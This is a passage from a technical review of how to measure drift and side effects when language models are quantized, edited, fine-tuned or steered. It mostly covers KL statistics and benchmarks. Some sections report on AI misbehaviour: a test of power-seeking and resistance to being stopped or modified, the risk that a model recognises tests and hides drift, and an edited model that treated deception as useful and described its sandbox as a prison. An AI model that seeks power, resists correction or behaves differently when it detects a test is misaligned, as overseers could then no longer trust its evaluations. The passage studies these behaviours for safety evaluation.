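This equals the usual formula because the extra terms cancel when p and q each sum to one. In the example, the three terms are 2.3, 7.3 and 0.9 millionths, so no large numbers cancel. The software has to calculate w from the differences between the two models' logits, because w can't be recovered accurately from the rounded probabilities. With this method, the KL on every token matched the result of a 64-bit calculation once that result was rounded to the working format.

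PyTorch's other KL function returned infinity for at least 97% of the tokens, because about 38% of the FP16 probabilities had rounded to zero. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes the same failure in Pythia-160M, even with 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.

By default, the standard function averages over the whole vocabulary as well as over the tokens of the text, which made the result so small that it rounded to zero. This default may also explain the implausibly small KL values published for ROME and MEMIT.

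These errors matter most when the drift is small. Yang and colleagues quantized each of the model's 28 layers on its own to see which was most sensitive. The standard function gave a negative mean KL for 24 layers and ranked 19 of the 378 pairs of layers in the wrong order.

### Inconsistent judges

Scores from a judge model add another kind of noise. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on MT-Bench matched its own majority verdict 97.5% of the time. But swapping the order of the two answers changed 12.7% of its verdicts, so a judge's comparison of the reference model's answer with the altered model's should cover both orders.

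*Rating Roulette* (2025) found much lower consistency on the same benchmark. Its most reliable judge, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment on all three runs in 61.3% of cases. The two studies used different judges and measures, so neither figure can be assumed to hold for another setup.

Lowering the judge's sampling temperature reduces the noise in its scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) attributes 38% to 100% of the variance between repeated scores to this temperature, depending on the judge. Averaging repeated scores also reduces the noise, but it can't correct a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient.

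### Null and random controls

The simplest control is to run the reference model a second time and treat the second run as if it came from an altered model. It should use the same hardware, software, prompts and judge as the real comparison.

A null intervention also checks the procedure for altering the model, because it carries out every step except the change itself. For steering, this means running the steering code with a strength of zero. For editing, it could mean replacing a weight matrix with an identical copy.

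As a null intervention on training, Yang and colleagues trained an exact copy of a small "teacher" network for 300 steps to match the teacher's predictions. The copy already matched them, so training should have changed nothing, but rounding errors in PyTorch's standard calculations moved the weights in every run. In the worst setting, the trained copy's top choice differed from the teacher's on 97% of the inputs. With a corrected calculation, no weight moved. Running the trained copy twice would not have revealed the problem, because its weights had already changed.

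A random control applies a change of the same size in a random direction, to test whether the drift depends on what the intervention does or only on how large it is. Size can be measured as the change to the weights or activations, or as the KL that change produces. Matching the weight or activation change shows whether the intervention disturbs predictions more than a random change would. This test can be easy to pass, as with the random steering direction that barely moved any behaviour score. Matching the KL shows whether the same amount of drift affects different predictions. Felicio made the KL-matched comparison for compression and found that compression shifted the margins between top tokens 0.92 to 1.01 times as much as random noise did.

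Lu and Ni found that rounding one weight matrix in Qwen3-32B to 4 bits produced as much KL as rounding the whole model (196 nats per text, compared with 193). As a control, they rounded the same matrix up or down at random. In a test at a quarter of the full change, the KL fell to a fifteenth, even though random rounding makes larger errors on average. The ordinary rounding did more damage because its errors happened to line up with a direction to which the model was very sensitive.

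### Is 5% more than 2%?

Suppose someone runs a reference model twice on 500 prompts and the two runs disagree on 10 of them, or 2%. The altered model disagrees with the first run on 25 prompts, or 5%. The excess is 3 percentage points. If the two rates came from independent samples, its standard error would be

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 500 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 500) = 0.0116

The rough 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 0.7 to 5.3 points. The altered model probably changed more answers than a rerun would, but the excess could be small.

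The samples aren't independent here, because both rates come from the same prompts and the same first run. A prompt with two nearly tied answers is likely to flip in both comparisons. A paired analysis uses this overlap by counting only the prompts that changed in one comparison and not the other. Suppose 8 of the 10 prompts that changed in the rerun also changed in the altered model. Then 17 prompts changed only in the altered model and 2 changed only in the rerun. The excess is still (17 − 2) / 500, or 3 points, but its standard error is now

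√(17 + 2 − (17 − 2)² / 500) / 500 = 0.0086

The interval narrows to 1.3–4.7 points. The paired analysis becomes more precise as the overlap between the two sets of changed prompts increases.

Both intervals are valid only if the 500 prompts are independent. If they were 100 questions in five wordings each, the answers to different wordings of a question would tend to change together. In one set of tests described below, this kind of correlation multiplied the variance by up to three. Tripling the variance would widen the first interval to between −0.9 and 6.9 points, and the excess would no longer be clearly above zero. Resampling whole questions, with all their wordings, accounts for this correlation when calculating the interval.

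If noise and the intervention both shift the margins by small, unrelated amounts, the squares of their flip rates add. With a measured flip rate of 5% and a noise floor of 2%, the intervention alone would then change about √(5² − 2²), or 4.6%, of the answers, rather than the 3% that subtraction gives. KL values for such shifts add directly, so subtracting the noise floor from a measured KL is more reasonable.

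### Detecting changes in disposition

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applies several of these controls to behaviour. A disposition is a stable tendency of a model, such as refusing dangerous requests. The test has 30 questions about whether the model seeks more resources or power than its task needs and 30 about whether it accepts being stopped or modified, with each question in six wordings, plus 35 harmful requests. A judge model labels each answer as aligned or not, and drift is the change in the percentage of aligned answers.

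Kaplan asked each version of the model every question twice. On the self-interest questions, the 95% interval for the difference between the two samples excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, which is the number expected by chance. The judge gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored the same answers, and it accounted for 2% to 16% of the variance in comparisons between models. Most of the rest came from the models' own random variation, so adding questions would improve precision more than finding a better judge.

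Kaplan also calculates the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. On the self-interest questions, this minimum was about 3 points for a model that gave aligned answers about 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for models with more varied answers. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving these values takes four times as many questions.

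To test whether the method detects real changes, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice. The table shows the drift on the self-interest questions, in percentage points, relative to the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice. Kaplan tested Qwen with and without step-by-step reasoning before its answers.

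| Harmful share | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

The comparison with correct-advice fine-tuning separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. This matters because training on correct advice also lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 points and, with reasoning off, Qwen's by 31 points. To find everything that fine-tuning changed, a developer would still need to compare the fine-tuned model with the original.

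Asking each version every question twice didn't capture all the noise. The unmodified Qwen's scores differed by up to about 3 points between servers, and the reasoning-on results compare models on different servers. Server differences are too small to explain the drift at 90% and above, but a difference of 1 or 2 points in the reasoning-on column means little.

Scoring a model with the same judge before and after a change cancels only part of the judge's bias, although Kaplan argues that the biases cancel. Suppose a judge catches 80% of misaligned answers and wrongly flags 4% of aligned ones. If the true misaligned rate rises from 5% to 15%, the measured rate rises from 7.8% to 15.4%. The comparison removes the constant part of the error, but the measured change is still 7.6 points instead of 10.

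A difference in judge scores may not reflect real drift if the intervention changes the kind of mistake the judge makes. Kaplan's judge had trouble with answers that misunderstood the question. With reasoning off, the correct-advice version of Qwen seemed 5 points more aligned than the original, but excluding those answers reduced the difference to 2.5 points, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

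Kaplan notes that the test misses changes in dispositions that no question covers and changes that the judge can't detect at all. It could also miss drift in a model that recognises a test and behaves differently. Two judge models rated the questions as very test-like, at 6 out of 7 on average. The self-interest questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others, but these experiments didn't include a model that hides drift on purpose.

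Test settings can also hide drift. With reasoning on, the version of Qwen trained on 75% harmful advice scored within 3 points of the version trained on correct advice. The same weights scored 30 points lower with reasoning off.

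## Does drift predict lost ability on other tasks?

Running a full set of benchmarks on every altered model takes a lot of time and computation, so it would be useful if one quick measurement of drift could show whether an intervention had damaged a model's other abilities. Researchers have tested this on fine-tuned, edited and compressed models, and on small adapters trained to imitate steering. In each case, models that drifted further tended to do worse on other tasks. This trend helps much less in judging a single model, or in setting a drift limit that works for more than one kind of intervention.

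### Forgetting after fine-tuning

A model that learns a new task often gets worse at earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether KL divergence from the reference model predicts how much the model forgets. They measured KL on prompts from the new task, so a developer could make the same measurement without data from the earlier tasks. These prompts are an unusual probe set for side effects, because fine-tuning is meant to change the model's behavior on them.

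They compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the model learns to reproduce answers from an outside source, such as a stronger model. In RL, the model generates its own answers, known as on-policy data, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with many different settings, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the RL models had lost less of their ability on the benchmarks than the SFT models.

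RL on language models takes a lot of compute, so most of the evidence about KL comes from a toy task. Shenfeld and colleagues first trained a small network to recognise pictures of clothes and handwritten digits. For the digits, any label of the right parity counted as correct, so "0" was correct for a picture of a 4. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes.

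The toy task has many correct solutions, some much closer to the reference model than others. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.16 and the odd digits 0.20 in total. Raising the probability of each even digit to 0.20 makes every answer correct, with a total variation of 0.20. Always answering "0" is also correct, but the total variation is 0.84. RL tends towards the closer solution because it samples the model's own answers and reinforces all the correct ones. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, RL converges on the correct solution with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model.

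The experiment included about 500 runs with each training method, counting models saved partway through training. A quadratic curve in forward KL predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, and RL and two versions of SFT with different labels all fell on the same curve. The R² was 0.93 for reverse KL, 0.80 for total variation, and at most 0.58 for measures of change in the weights or activations. The lower score for total variation is a little surprising, because it is the better guide to how many top tokens change. It may do worse here because it can't exceed 1, so it has little room to separate models that have already moved most of their probability.

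The best evidence that closeness itself matters comes from training a network with SFT on labels calculated to be as close to the reference model as possible while still being correct. In the example above, these labels give each even digit a probability of 0.20. The resulting network forgot even less than the RL networks, so RL's advantage in this task seems to come from the solution it finds, not from the training algorithm.

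For the language models, R² was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates and note that the errors average to zero. But that is true of any least-squares curve with a constant term, so it doesn't show that the remaining variation is noise. They also say they don't know why a large KL on the new task disrupts old knowledge, or whether the relation holds for the largest models.

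### A weaker relation on other tasks

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2026) also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When Llama-3.1-8B learned an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, SFT lowered its average accuracy on other tasks by 36.4 points, while GRPO, a common RL method, raised it by 0.5. RL often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but removing it made little difference in most cases. SFT also caused much less forgetting when the model generated fresh training answers at the start of each pass through the data. On-policy data therefore seem to matter more than the other features of RL.

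They found a weaker relation between KL and lost ability on other tasks than Shenfeld and colleagues did. Each cell below gives the KL on the new task, then the average number of points lost on other tasks.

| Model | New task | SFT on the model's own answers | SFT on a larger model's answers | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Following instructions | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
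| Llama-3.2-1B | MMLU | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Following instructions | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | MMLU | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

The correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52 across all 18 results. The rank correlation was 0.54, so a few very large KL values aren't responsible for the weak relation. RL had both the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every row. But of the two SFT models, the one with the higher KL forgot more in only two of the six rows.

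KL values from different tasks are even harder to compare. Qwen lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0, while Llama lost nothing at 70.6. Some tasks probably require a larger change in behaviour than others, and that change may do little harm elsewhere. Longer answers also produce a higher KL if summed over all tokens. Neither problem arises in the toy experiment, where every network learned the same task and gave a single label. Chen and colleagues also estimated KL from only 100 examples, so some of the disagreement may be noise.

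The results for SFT on the model's own answers seem to conflict with the toy experiment. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers to each question from the starting model and trained it on the correct ones. In theory, those answers come from the correct solution closest to the starting model, yet Llama lost 34.6 points after training on MMLU. It had also moved far from its starting point, with a KL of 39.3 compared with 4.1 for RL. A likely reason is that the model overfitted to a few sampled answers. Choosing training data close to the reference model doesn't guarantee low drift, so one still has to measure the trained model's drift.

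### Perplexity as a warning of collapse

A single edit can ruin a model. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to insert into GPT-J the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, and the model then produced incoherent text. To find other cases without running benchmarks after every edit, they measured perplexity on 50 ordinary English sentences. Perplexity measures capability, not distance from the reference model, but a large rise from the reference model's value suggests that the edited model's predictions have changed a lot.

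To test this warning sign, they edited three models to 23 different levels of perplexity each and ran benchmarks at every level. Scores on all the benchmarks fell as perplexity rose, and every rank correlation was statistically significant. They defined collapse as a perplexity above 1,000. By this standard, 77 single ROME edits from CounterFact collapsed GPT-2 XL, 85 collapsed GPT-J and 21 collapsed Llama-2-7B.

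The usual locality test could miss these collapses. After an edit that changed the maker of the software Motion from Apple to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL passed the test, but its perplexity was 6,275 and its accuracy on PIQA was 54.6%, close to guessing. After another edit, which moved Vanderbilt University's headquarters from Nashville to Toronto, the model failed the test, but its perplexity and its PIQA accuracy of 70.8% were almost unchanged.

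This evidence covers severe damage much better than mild damage. Yang and colleagues spread 20 of the 23 levels as evenly as they could between the original perplexity and 1,000, or about 50 apart. Unedited Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 37, so even the second level would have been more than double the original. The table shows this model's results after 107 consecutive ordinary edits, with benchmark scores in percent.

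| | Perplexity | PIQA | HellaSwag | MMLU (four subjects) | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.3 | 78.5 | 57.1 | 36.9 | 18.6 |
| After ROME | 37.5 | 78.0 | 56.6 | 36.8 | 17.3 |
| After MEMIT | 99.8 | 70.7 | 47.5 | 28.3 | 1.2 |
| Guessing | – | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |

After the MEMIT edits, the model's perplexity was only a tenth of the collapse threshold, but the model could answer almost none of the questions in Natural Questions, a test of factual recall. Its perplexity had nearly tripled, so comparing it with the original value would have revealed a problem. Yang and colleagues recommend perplexity only for detecting drastic changes, and these results support that limited use.

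Later work on editing suggests that perplexity is better for detecting a collapse than for predicting one. In Hakimi and colleagues' experiments with OVE-MA, perplexity rose little over the first 50 edits and then jumped by the 100th. Newer editors such as FisherEdit can keep perplexity nearly flat, so a collapse threshold is little help in judging which of two such editors does less damage.

### A safe level of KL for compressed models

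Developers who compress a model want to know how much drift they can accept before the model loses accuracy. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of six models and measured each model's KL from the original and its accuracy in reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, code and retrieval. All six models kept their original accuracy while KL stayed below 0.01 nats.

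Above that level, accuracy eventually began to fall, at a point that depended on the model and the task. Larger models tolerated more drift. Retrieval (finding a piece of information in a long text) was the most robust task, while mathematics and code were more sensitive. Since these models contained artificial noise, the 0.01 limit is only indirect evidence about quantized models.

Helcig and colleagues don't apply a single KL limit to every model. For small amounts of drift, they found that accuracy falls roughly in proportion to KL:

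share of accuracy kept ≈ 1 − α × KL

A developer can therefore quantize a model once, measure its KL and its benchmark scores, and calculate α. For example, a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B made with the QTIP method had a KL of 0.0172 and kept 97.94% of the original's accuracy. Dividing the lost fraction, 0.0206, by 0.0172 gives an α of 1.2. Keeping 99% of the accuracy would then require a KL below 0.01 / 1.2, or about 0.008.

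The line holds only over a limited range. It predicts that a 3-bit version with a KL of 0.051 would keep 93.9% of its accuracy, but that version kept 96.0%. For this reason, Helcig and colleagues advise against calibrating on 3-bit versions. Their procedure also measures the final model's KL and rejects the model if that KL is too far from the predicted value.

Calibration is also unreliable when the loss is too small to measure well. Two 4-bit versions of Llama-3.3-70B were made with QTIP and another method, YAQA. The QTIP version drifted more (a KL of 0.0244 versus 0.0150) but kept slightly more of the original model's accuracy (99.9% versus 99.5%). The KL limit for keeping 99% of accuracy is 0.24 when calculated from the QTIP version and 0.03 when calculated from the YAQA version. Even an uncompressed model's scores vary by about 1% between runs, so neither limit is reliable. Still, one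 limit won't suit both this model and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which lost about 2% of its accuracy at a lower KL than that of the 70B model's QTIP version.

A limit based on accuracy can also allow other side effects. Helcig and colleagues compressed Qwen3-8B to 4.72 bits per weight without reducing its accuracy on GSM8K, but the compressed model used 2.2% more tokens to reason through the problems. A 5.70-bit version, chosen to keep total variation to about 0.01, showed no such increase. A company that pays for every generated token would therefore have avoided this extra cost by using the stricter limit on drift instead of the limit on accuracy.

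### Drift inside the model

Drift in a model's internal activations might also predict damage. In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) wanted DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to stop reasoning soon after it found an answer. They found a direction in the layer 18 activations that shortened the model's reasoning when they steered along it, then trained LoRA adapters to produce the same effect without steering.

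Some adapters learned only to move the activations along this direction, which left them free to change everything else. Others learned to reproduce the whole steered activation, including the parts that steering leaves alone. Jayabahu and Adeleke split each activation into a part along the direction and a perpendicular part, h⊥, and measured

off-axis drift = median of ‖h⊥ (altered) − h⊥ (reference)‖ / size of the steering push

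Off-axis drift was measured under teacher forcing. It was 0.27 and 0.30 for the two adapters that reproduced the whole activation, and ranged from 0.47 to 1.19 for the other eight. Across all ten adapters, the rank correlation between drift and accuracy was −0.80.

With only ten adapters, a correlation of −0.80 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to −0.95, even if we treat the adapters as independent. Jayabahu and Adeleke also calculated the correlation from accuracy on the 24 problems they had used for training, so it isn't evidence about abilities on other tasks. When they penalised off-axis drift, the intended movement along the direction almost disappeared too, so they couldn't test whether the drift had caused the damage.

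Looking inside the model also may not have been necessary. The ten adapters rank in almost the same order by off-axis drift as by the reported median KL between their predictions and the reference model's (a rank correlation of about 0.95), so output KL would probably have predicted their accuracy about as well. In Shenfeld and colleagues' toy task, KL predicted forgetting much better than changes in the activations did.

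The adapter with the most drift lowered accuracy from 81% to 57%, but it may not have made the model worse at mathematics. The model failed to finish reasoning within the 16,000-token limit in 39% of its attempts, compared with 5% before training. If unfinished attempts counted as wrong, they could account for the whole loss.

### Many models and one model

A strong correlation across many altered models can still leave a lot of uncertainty about any one of them. Suppose forgetting varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 points. A prediction based on drift then has a typical error of

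10 × √(1 − R²)

The toy task's R² of 0.96 gives an error of 2 points. The R² of 0.71 that Shenfeld and colleagues found for language models gives an error of 5.4 points. Chen and colleagues' correlation of 0.52 corresponds to an R² of 0.27 and an error of 8.5 points, which is hardly better than guessing the average every time.

These errors apply only to new models that resemble the ones in the study. A correlation is usually stronger when the sample runs from nearly intact models to ruined ones, as in the perplexity experiments. Developers more often choose between mildly damaged models, where the correlation can disappear, as it did for lightly compressed versions of Qwen and Devstral.

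Some of the correlation may also come from differences between methods. In Chen and colleagues' results, KL clearly separated RL from SFT, but it was much less informative if you already knew which method had produced a model. To show that drift is useful for judging individual models, researchers would have to use it to predict ability loss in models they hadn't used to fit the relation, including models made by the same method.

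### Why a threshold may not transfer

The 0.01 limit for compressed models would have been misleading for the halt adapters. The most damaging one had a median KL of 0.0015 nats. A median can be far below the mean, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but even the mean can miss this kind of damage. The reference model reasoned for about 6,500 tokens on average and then produced a token to end its reasoning. Suppose an intervention made that token so improbable that its KL was 5 nats, but didn't change any other prediction. The model might never stop reasoning, yet the mean KL would be only 5 / 6,500, or about 0.0008 nats.

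Random noise in the weights disturbs many predictions at once and is unlikely to affect only one important token, so drift on general text is a reasonable guide to damage elsewhere. An edit or a fine-tuned adapter can do concentrated damage that average drift on general text misses, as with the tokens that OVE-MA suppressed.

Thresholds also depend on how researchers calculate drift. Helcig and colleagues average over token positions and include only the reference model's ten most probable tokens, whereas Chen and colleagues report KL values in the hundreds on Countdown. A limit of 0.01 on Helcig and colleagues' scale therefore has no obvious equivalent on Chen and colleagues' scale.

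Another risk is that developers who use KL to choose the intervention itself may reduce drift more on their calibration text than on other text. Helcig and colleagues chose their compressed models this way but tested them on separate benchmarks, where the models kept at least 99% of their accuracy on average.

To set a threshold for a new kind of intervention, a developer would need drift and benchmark scores for several models altered in that way, and for some more models to test the threshold on. This takes many of the benchmark runs that the threshold was supposed to save, so it is worthwhile only if the developer expects to make many more models of the same kind.

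## How can drift locate an unintended change, and what does it miss?

A drift score shows how much a model's predictions changed, but someone who wants to fix a side effect also needs to know what changed and on which inputs. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues automated much of this search in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026). For one test case, they used ROME to change ten facts in a Llama-3-8B model, one after another. One edit placed the death of Abel Seyler, an eighteenth-century theatre director, in Tirana, Albania, and another had a man called Mohammad Naseem living in Tajikistan when he died.

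### Comparing intended and unintended change

The first step is to split the probe set, because an average over all inputs would mix the intended change with any side effects. These are the edited model's results on four kinds of input.

| Inputs | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited facts | Accuracy on the new answers | 35.8% | 98.3% |
| Facts that follow from an edit | Accuracy on the new answers | 57.1% | 59.2% |
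| Facts about similar subjects | Locality score | – | 80.3% |
| Statements about personality and values | Average shift in agreement | – | 1.5 points |

The last row comes from a collection of 135 traits, with 1,000 statements for each. The model is asked whether it would say a given statement, and the test compares its probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. A shift of 1.5 points is very small, so someone who relied on this test would have concluded that the edits had not changed the model's general behaviour.

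One can then divide the intended change by the unintended one. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, do this for an image model that they steer, for example to make a face smile. Classifiers score each picture for the target attribute and for other attributes, such as age, before and after steering. The editing precision ratio is

EPR = average change in the target score / average change in the other scores

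Passing the pictures through the model without steering gave a ratio of 0.68 for smiling. The new method reached 4.47 and the best of five existing methods reached 3.36, though both varied a lot between pictures. Slider, another existing method, scored 0.95, so it changed the smile slightly less than it changed the average other attribute.

The ratio of intended to unintended change depends on which other attributes one includes. Adding several that the intervention could never affect lowers the average unintended change and raises the ratio without changing the pictures. The ratio also depends on the measure of change. If an edit shifts the logits a tenth as far on unrelated prompts as on its targets, and both shifts are small, the ratio is about 10 for total variation but about 100 for KL divergence, because KL grows with the square of the shift.

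For the edited Llama model, accuracy on the new answers rose by 62.5 points while agreement with the persona statements moved by 1.5, a ratio of about 42. The comparison is loose because the two scores measure different things. On its own, it would have made the edits look very precise, but they looked less precise in the text the model wrote.

### From changed text to a tested description

Pope and colleagues had the original and edited models write short answers to the same prompts. They used the persona statements as well as TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and BOLD, a collection of sentence openings from Wikipedia. They sorted the prompts into 200 groups by subject and set aside some prompts from each group for testing.

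For each group, a language model (GPT-5) read 20 answers from each version and wrote a description of how they differed. A second language model, the judge, then received the description and one answer to a prompt that GPT-5 had not been given. The judge was not told which version wrote the answer, and rated from 0 to 100 how well it matched the description of the original model. The judge rated 200 answers per description.

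If the description is useful, the judge should give higher ratings to the original model's answers. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that it rates a random answer from the original model above a random answer from the edited one. Guessing gives 0.5. For N answers, half from each model, the standard error under guessing is about

1 / √(3N)

With 200 answers, the standard error is 0.041, so a single description would need an AUC of about 0.57 to pass an ordinary 5% test. Pope and colleagues tested many descriptions, so they used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to keep false discoveries to 5% of the accepted descriptions for each source of prompts. Ong and colleagues had applied the same correction to steering side effects.

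On average over three runs, 41 of the 135 descriptions from the persona prompts passed, as did 37 of the 50 from BOLD and 13 of the 15 from TruthfulQA. The expected number of false discoveries among the 41 is at most about two. The table lists five of the descriptions.

| Prompts about | What the edited model did more often | Shift in "Yes" | AUC, same group | AUC, other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
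| Entertainers | Presented them as political figures, often linked to Albania or the USSR | – | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Awards, culture and sport | Turned to human rights in places such as Belarus, Tajikistan and Albania | – | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Neuroticism | Answered like a clinician, with diagnoses and rating scales | −0.5 points | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Escaping a sandbox | Described the sandbox as a prison | −1.1 points | 0.58 | 0.49 |
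| Doing wrong for a good outcome | Treated deception as a useful tool | −1.7 points | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Ranking the descriptions by AUC shows where to look first. The drift towards Albania and human rights is by far the clearest finding, and it probably comes from two of the ten new answers, Tirana and Tajikistan. The Tirana edit had a perfect locality score, so the usual test for side effects did not detect the drift. Pope and colleagues' suggestion that the clinical style may come from the question format of the edits is more speculative.

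They also report that the edited model became more willing to justify harm or deception, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The AUCs for the last two rows are only slightly above chance, and the descriptions were almost useless on other groups of prompts. Each description also lists several differences, and the judge may have relied on only one of them. For instance, the full description for the last row mentions religious and psychological language as well as deception. A description that passes is therefore useful for telling the two models apart, but parts of it may be false.

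Two follow-up tests would strengthen the diagnosis. One is to give both models new prompts about entertainers and count the answers that mention Albania or the USSR, which would show how often the side effect occurs. The other is to repeat the edits without the one about Tirana. If Albania then disappeared from the answers, that edit would almost certainly be the cause.

To test the procedure's reliability, Pope and colleagues secretly told one copy of a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas, such as a Buddhist or someone who wants power. In every run, at least one description identified the persona, even with the prompts written for that persona excluded. On average, 65% of the descriptions identified it. These were large changes, with a typical AUC of 0.94, so the result is weak evidence of how often the procedure would find a subtle one. Where the model barely expressed its persona,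 as with opposition to LGBTQ rights, only 10% of the descriptions identified it.

The number of accepted descriptions also depends on the judge. On average across the three sources of prompts, 29 descriptions of the edited Llama model passed with the main judge, 17 with GPT-5-nano and 14 with Gemini. With all three judges, the edits ranked as a smaller change than training the model on another model's reasoning and a larger one than training it to forget Harry Potter. The broad ranking of interventions is therefore more trustworthy than the exact list of side effects. Repeating the test with a second judge is affordable, at about ten US cents per description.

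### Searching for the words that drifted most

The Llama procedure can only rank prompts that somebody has already collected. In *DriftScope*, Laria, Han and colleagues (2026) instead search for words that reveal drift. They study text-to-image models that developers have fine-tuned to draw something new, such as a particular dog, or to stop drawing something, such as nudity.

Developers usually check an edited image model with FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the overall statistics of two large collections of images. Removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a method called SPM produced an FID of only 3.6 between the original and altered models' images. Another method, which nearly ruined the model, scored 322.

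To look for damage to particular concepts, Laria and colleagues had each model generate 240 pictures of every class in CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten kinds of object and animal. They averaged the features of each class's pictures and assigned real photographs to the class with the closest average. If a model has become worse at generating frogs, the average for its frog pictures will match real frogs poorly. After SPM, accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by 18.9 points. A drop of that size in one class alone would lower the ten-class average by only 1.9 points.

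The worst of ten classes will look somewhat bad by chance, so it should be compared with the worst class when the original model generates all its images again. In a separate analysis of image features, Laria and colleagues ran the original model with new random seeds and found much smaller differences than most of the alterations caused. This makes it unlikely that the whole pattern is noise, but it doesn't give a margin of error for the 18.9 points.

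They also read too much into the results for DreamBooth, a method for teaching a model a new subject. Accuracy on a set of flower photographs fell by 2.9 points on average, with a standard deviation of 12.2. By their own description, that standard deviation measures variation between models trained on ten different subjects, but they take it as a sign that a few kinds of flower suffered badly.

DriftScope itself starts with a template such as "A photo of a ___" and looks for the word that makes the two models differ most. An image model begins with random noise and removes it in steps. At each step, its cross-attention maps record how strongly each word in the prompt influences each part of the picture. The drift for a prompt is

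D = (1/S) Σ_s Σ_ℓ ‖A_ref − A_alt‖₁

A_ref and A_alt are the maps of the reference and altered models at layer ℓ when both models start from the same noise s, and the bars mean the sum of absolute differences. A language model proposes the missing word, and the software repeatedly adjusts that model's input to increase D. Laria and colleagues ran the search 100 times on each of five templates and kept the five words that came up most often. They then reversed the search to find words with little drift.

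After nudity removal with SPM, the high-drift words included "body", "goddess" and "woman". These words are related to nudity, but a developer would still want to know that ordinary pictures of women had changed. With ESD, another removal method, the high-drift words included the more surprising "seal", "cross" and "boyfriend".

To test the rankings, they generated 100 pairs of pictures for each word, with one picture from each model in every pair, and measured how similar the two pictures were. If a ranking is good, the pairs for its high-drift words should be clearly less similar than those for other words.

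| Alteration | Similarity, high-drift words | Similarity, low-drift words |
|---|---|---|
| SPM | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| ESD | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The ranking worked well for SPM but not on the newest model. After that model was fine-tuned on a dog, its high-drift words included "bible", "dragon" and "devil", but pictures of low-drift words had changed just as much. The test also measured how similar the pictures were rather than how much accuracy fell, so we don't know whether DriftScope would have found the class that lost 18.9 points. The method needs a lot of computation, and it stops being useful when an alteration has damaged the whole model, because every word then drifts.

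### Inputs outside the probe set

A side effect can easily go unnoticed if no prompt brings it out. For example, when Pope and colleagues tested the Llama-2-7B model that had learned to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 descriptions from the persona prompts passed. On average, fewer than one of the 15 from TruthfulQA passed, but about 10 of the 50 from BOLD did. When completing sentences about real people and organisations that had nothing to do with Harry Potter, the altered model more often left blanks or gave vague or false details.

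The simplest remedy is to measure drift on several very different sets of prompts. These still can't cover everything a model might do, and a model that can detect tests may behave differently on all of them than it does in ordinary use.

In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) create test inputs by adding random noise to prompts from CounterFact instead of writing new ones. (This is not the Liu group that compared ten editing methods.) A language model converts each token into a vector, called an embedding, and they add the noise to the embeddings of the subject, the relation (such as "native language") or the whole prompt. The resulting inputs lie near the edited fact but correspond to no actual sentence. They run each input through the model before and after editing and measure the cosine similarity between the final hidden states.

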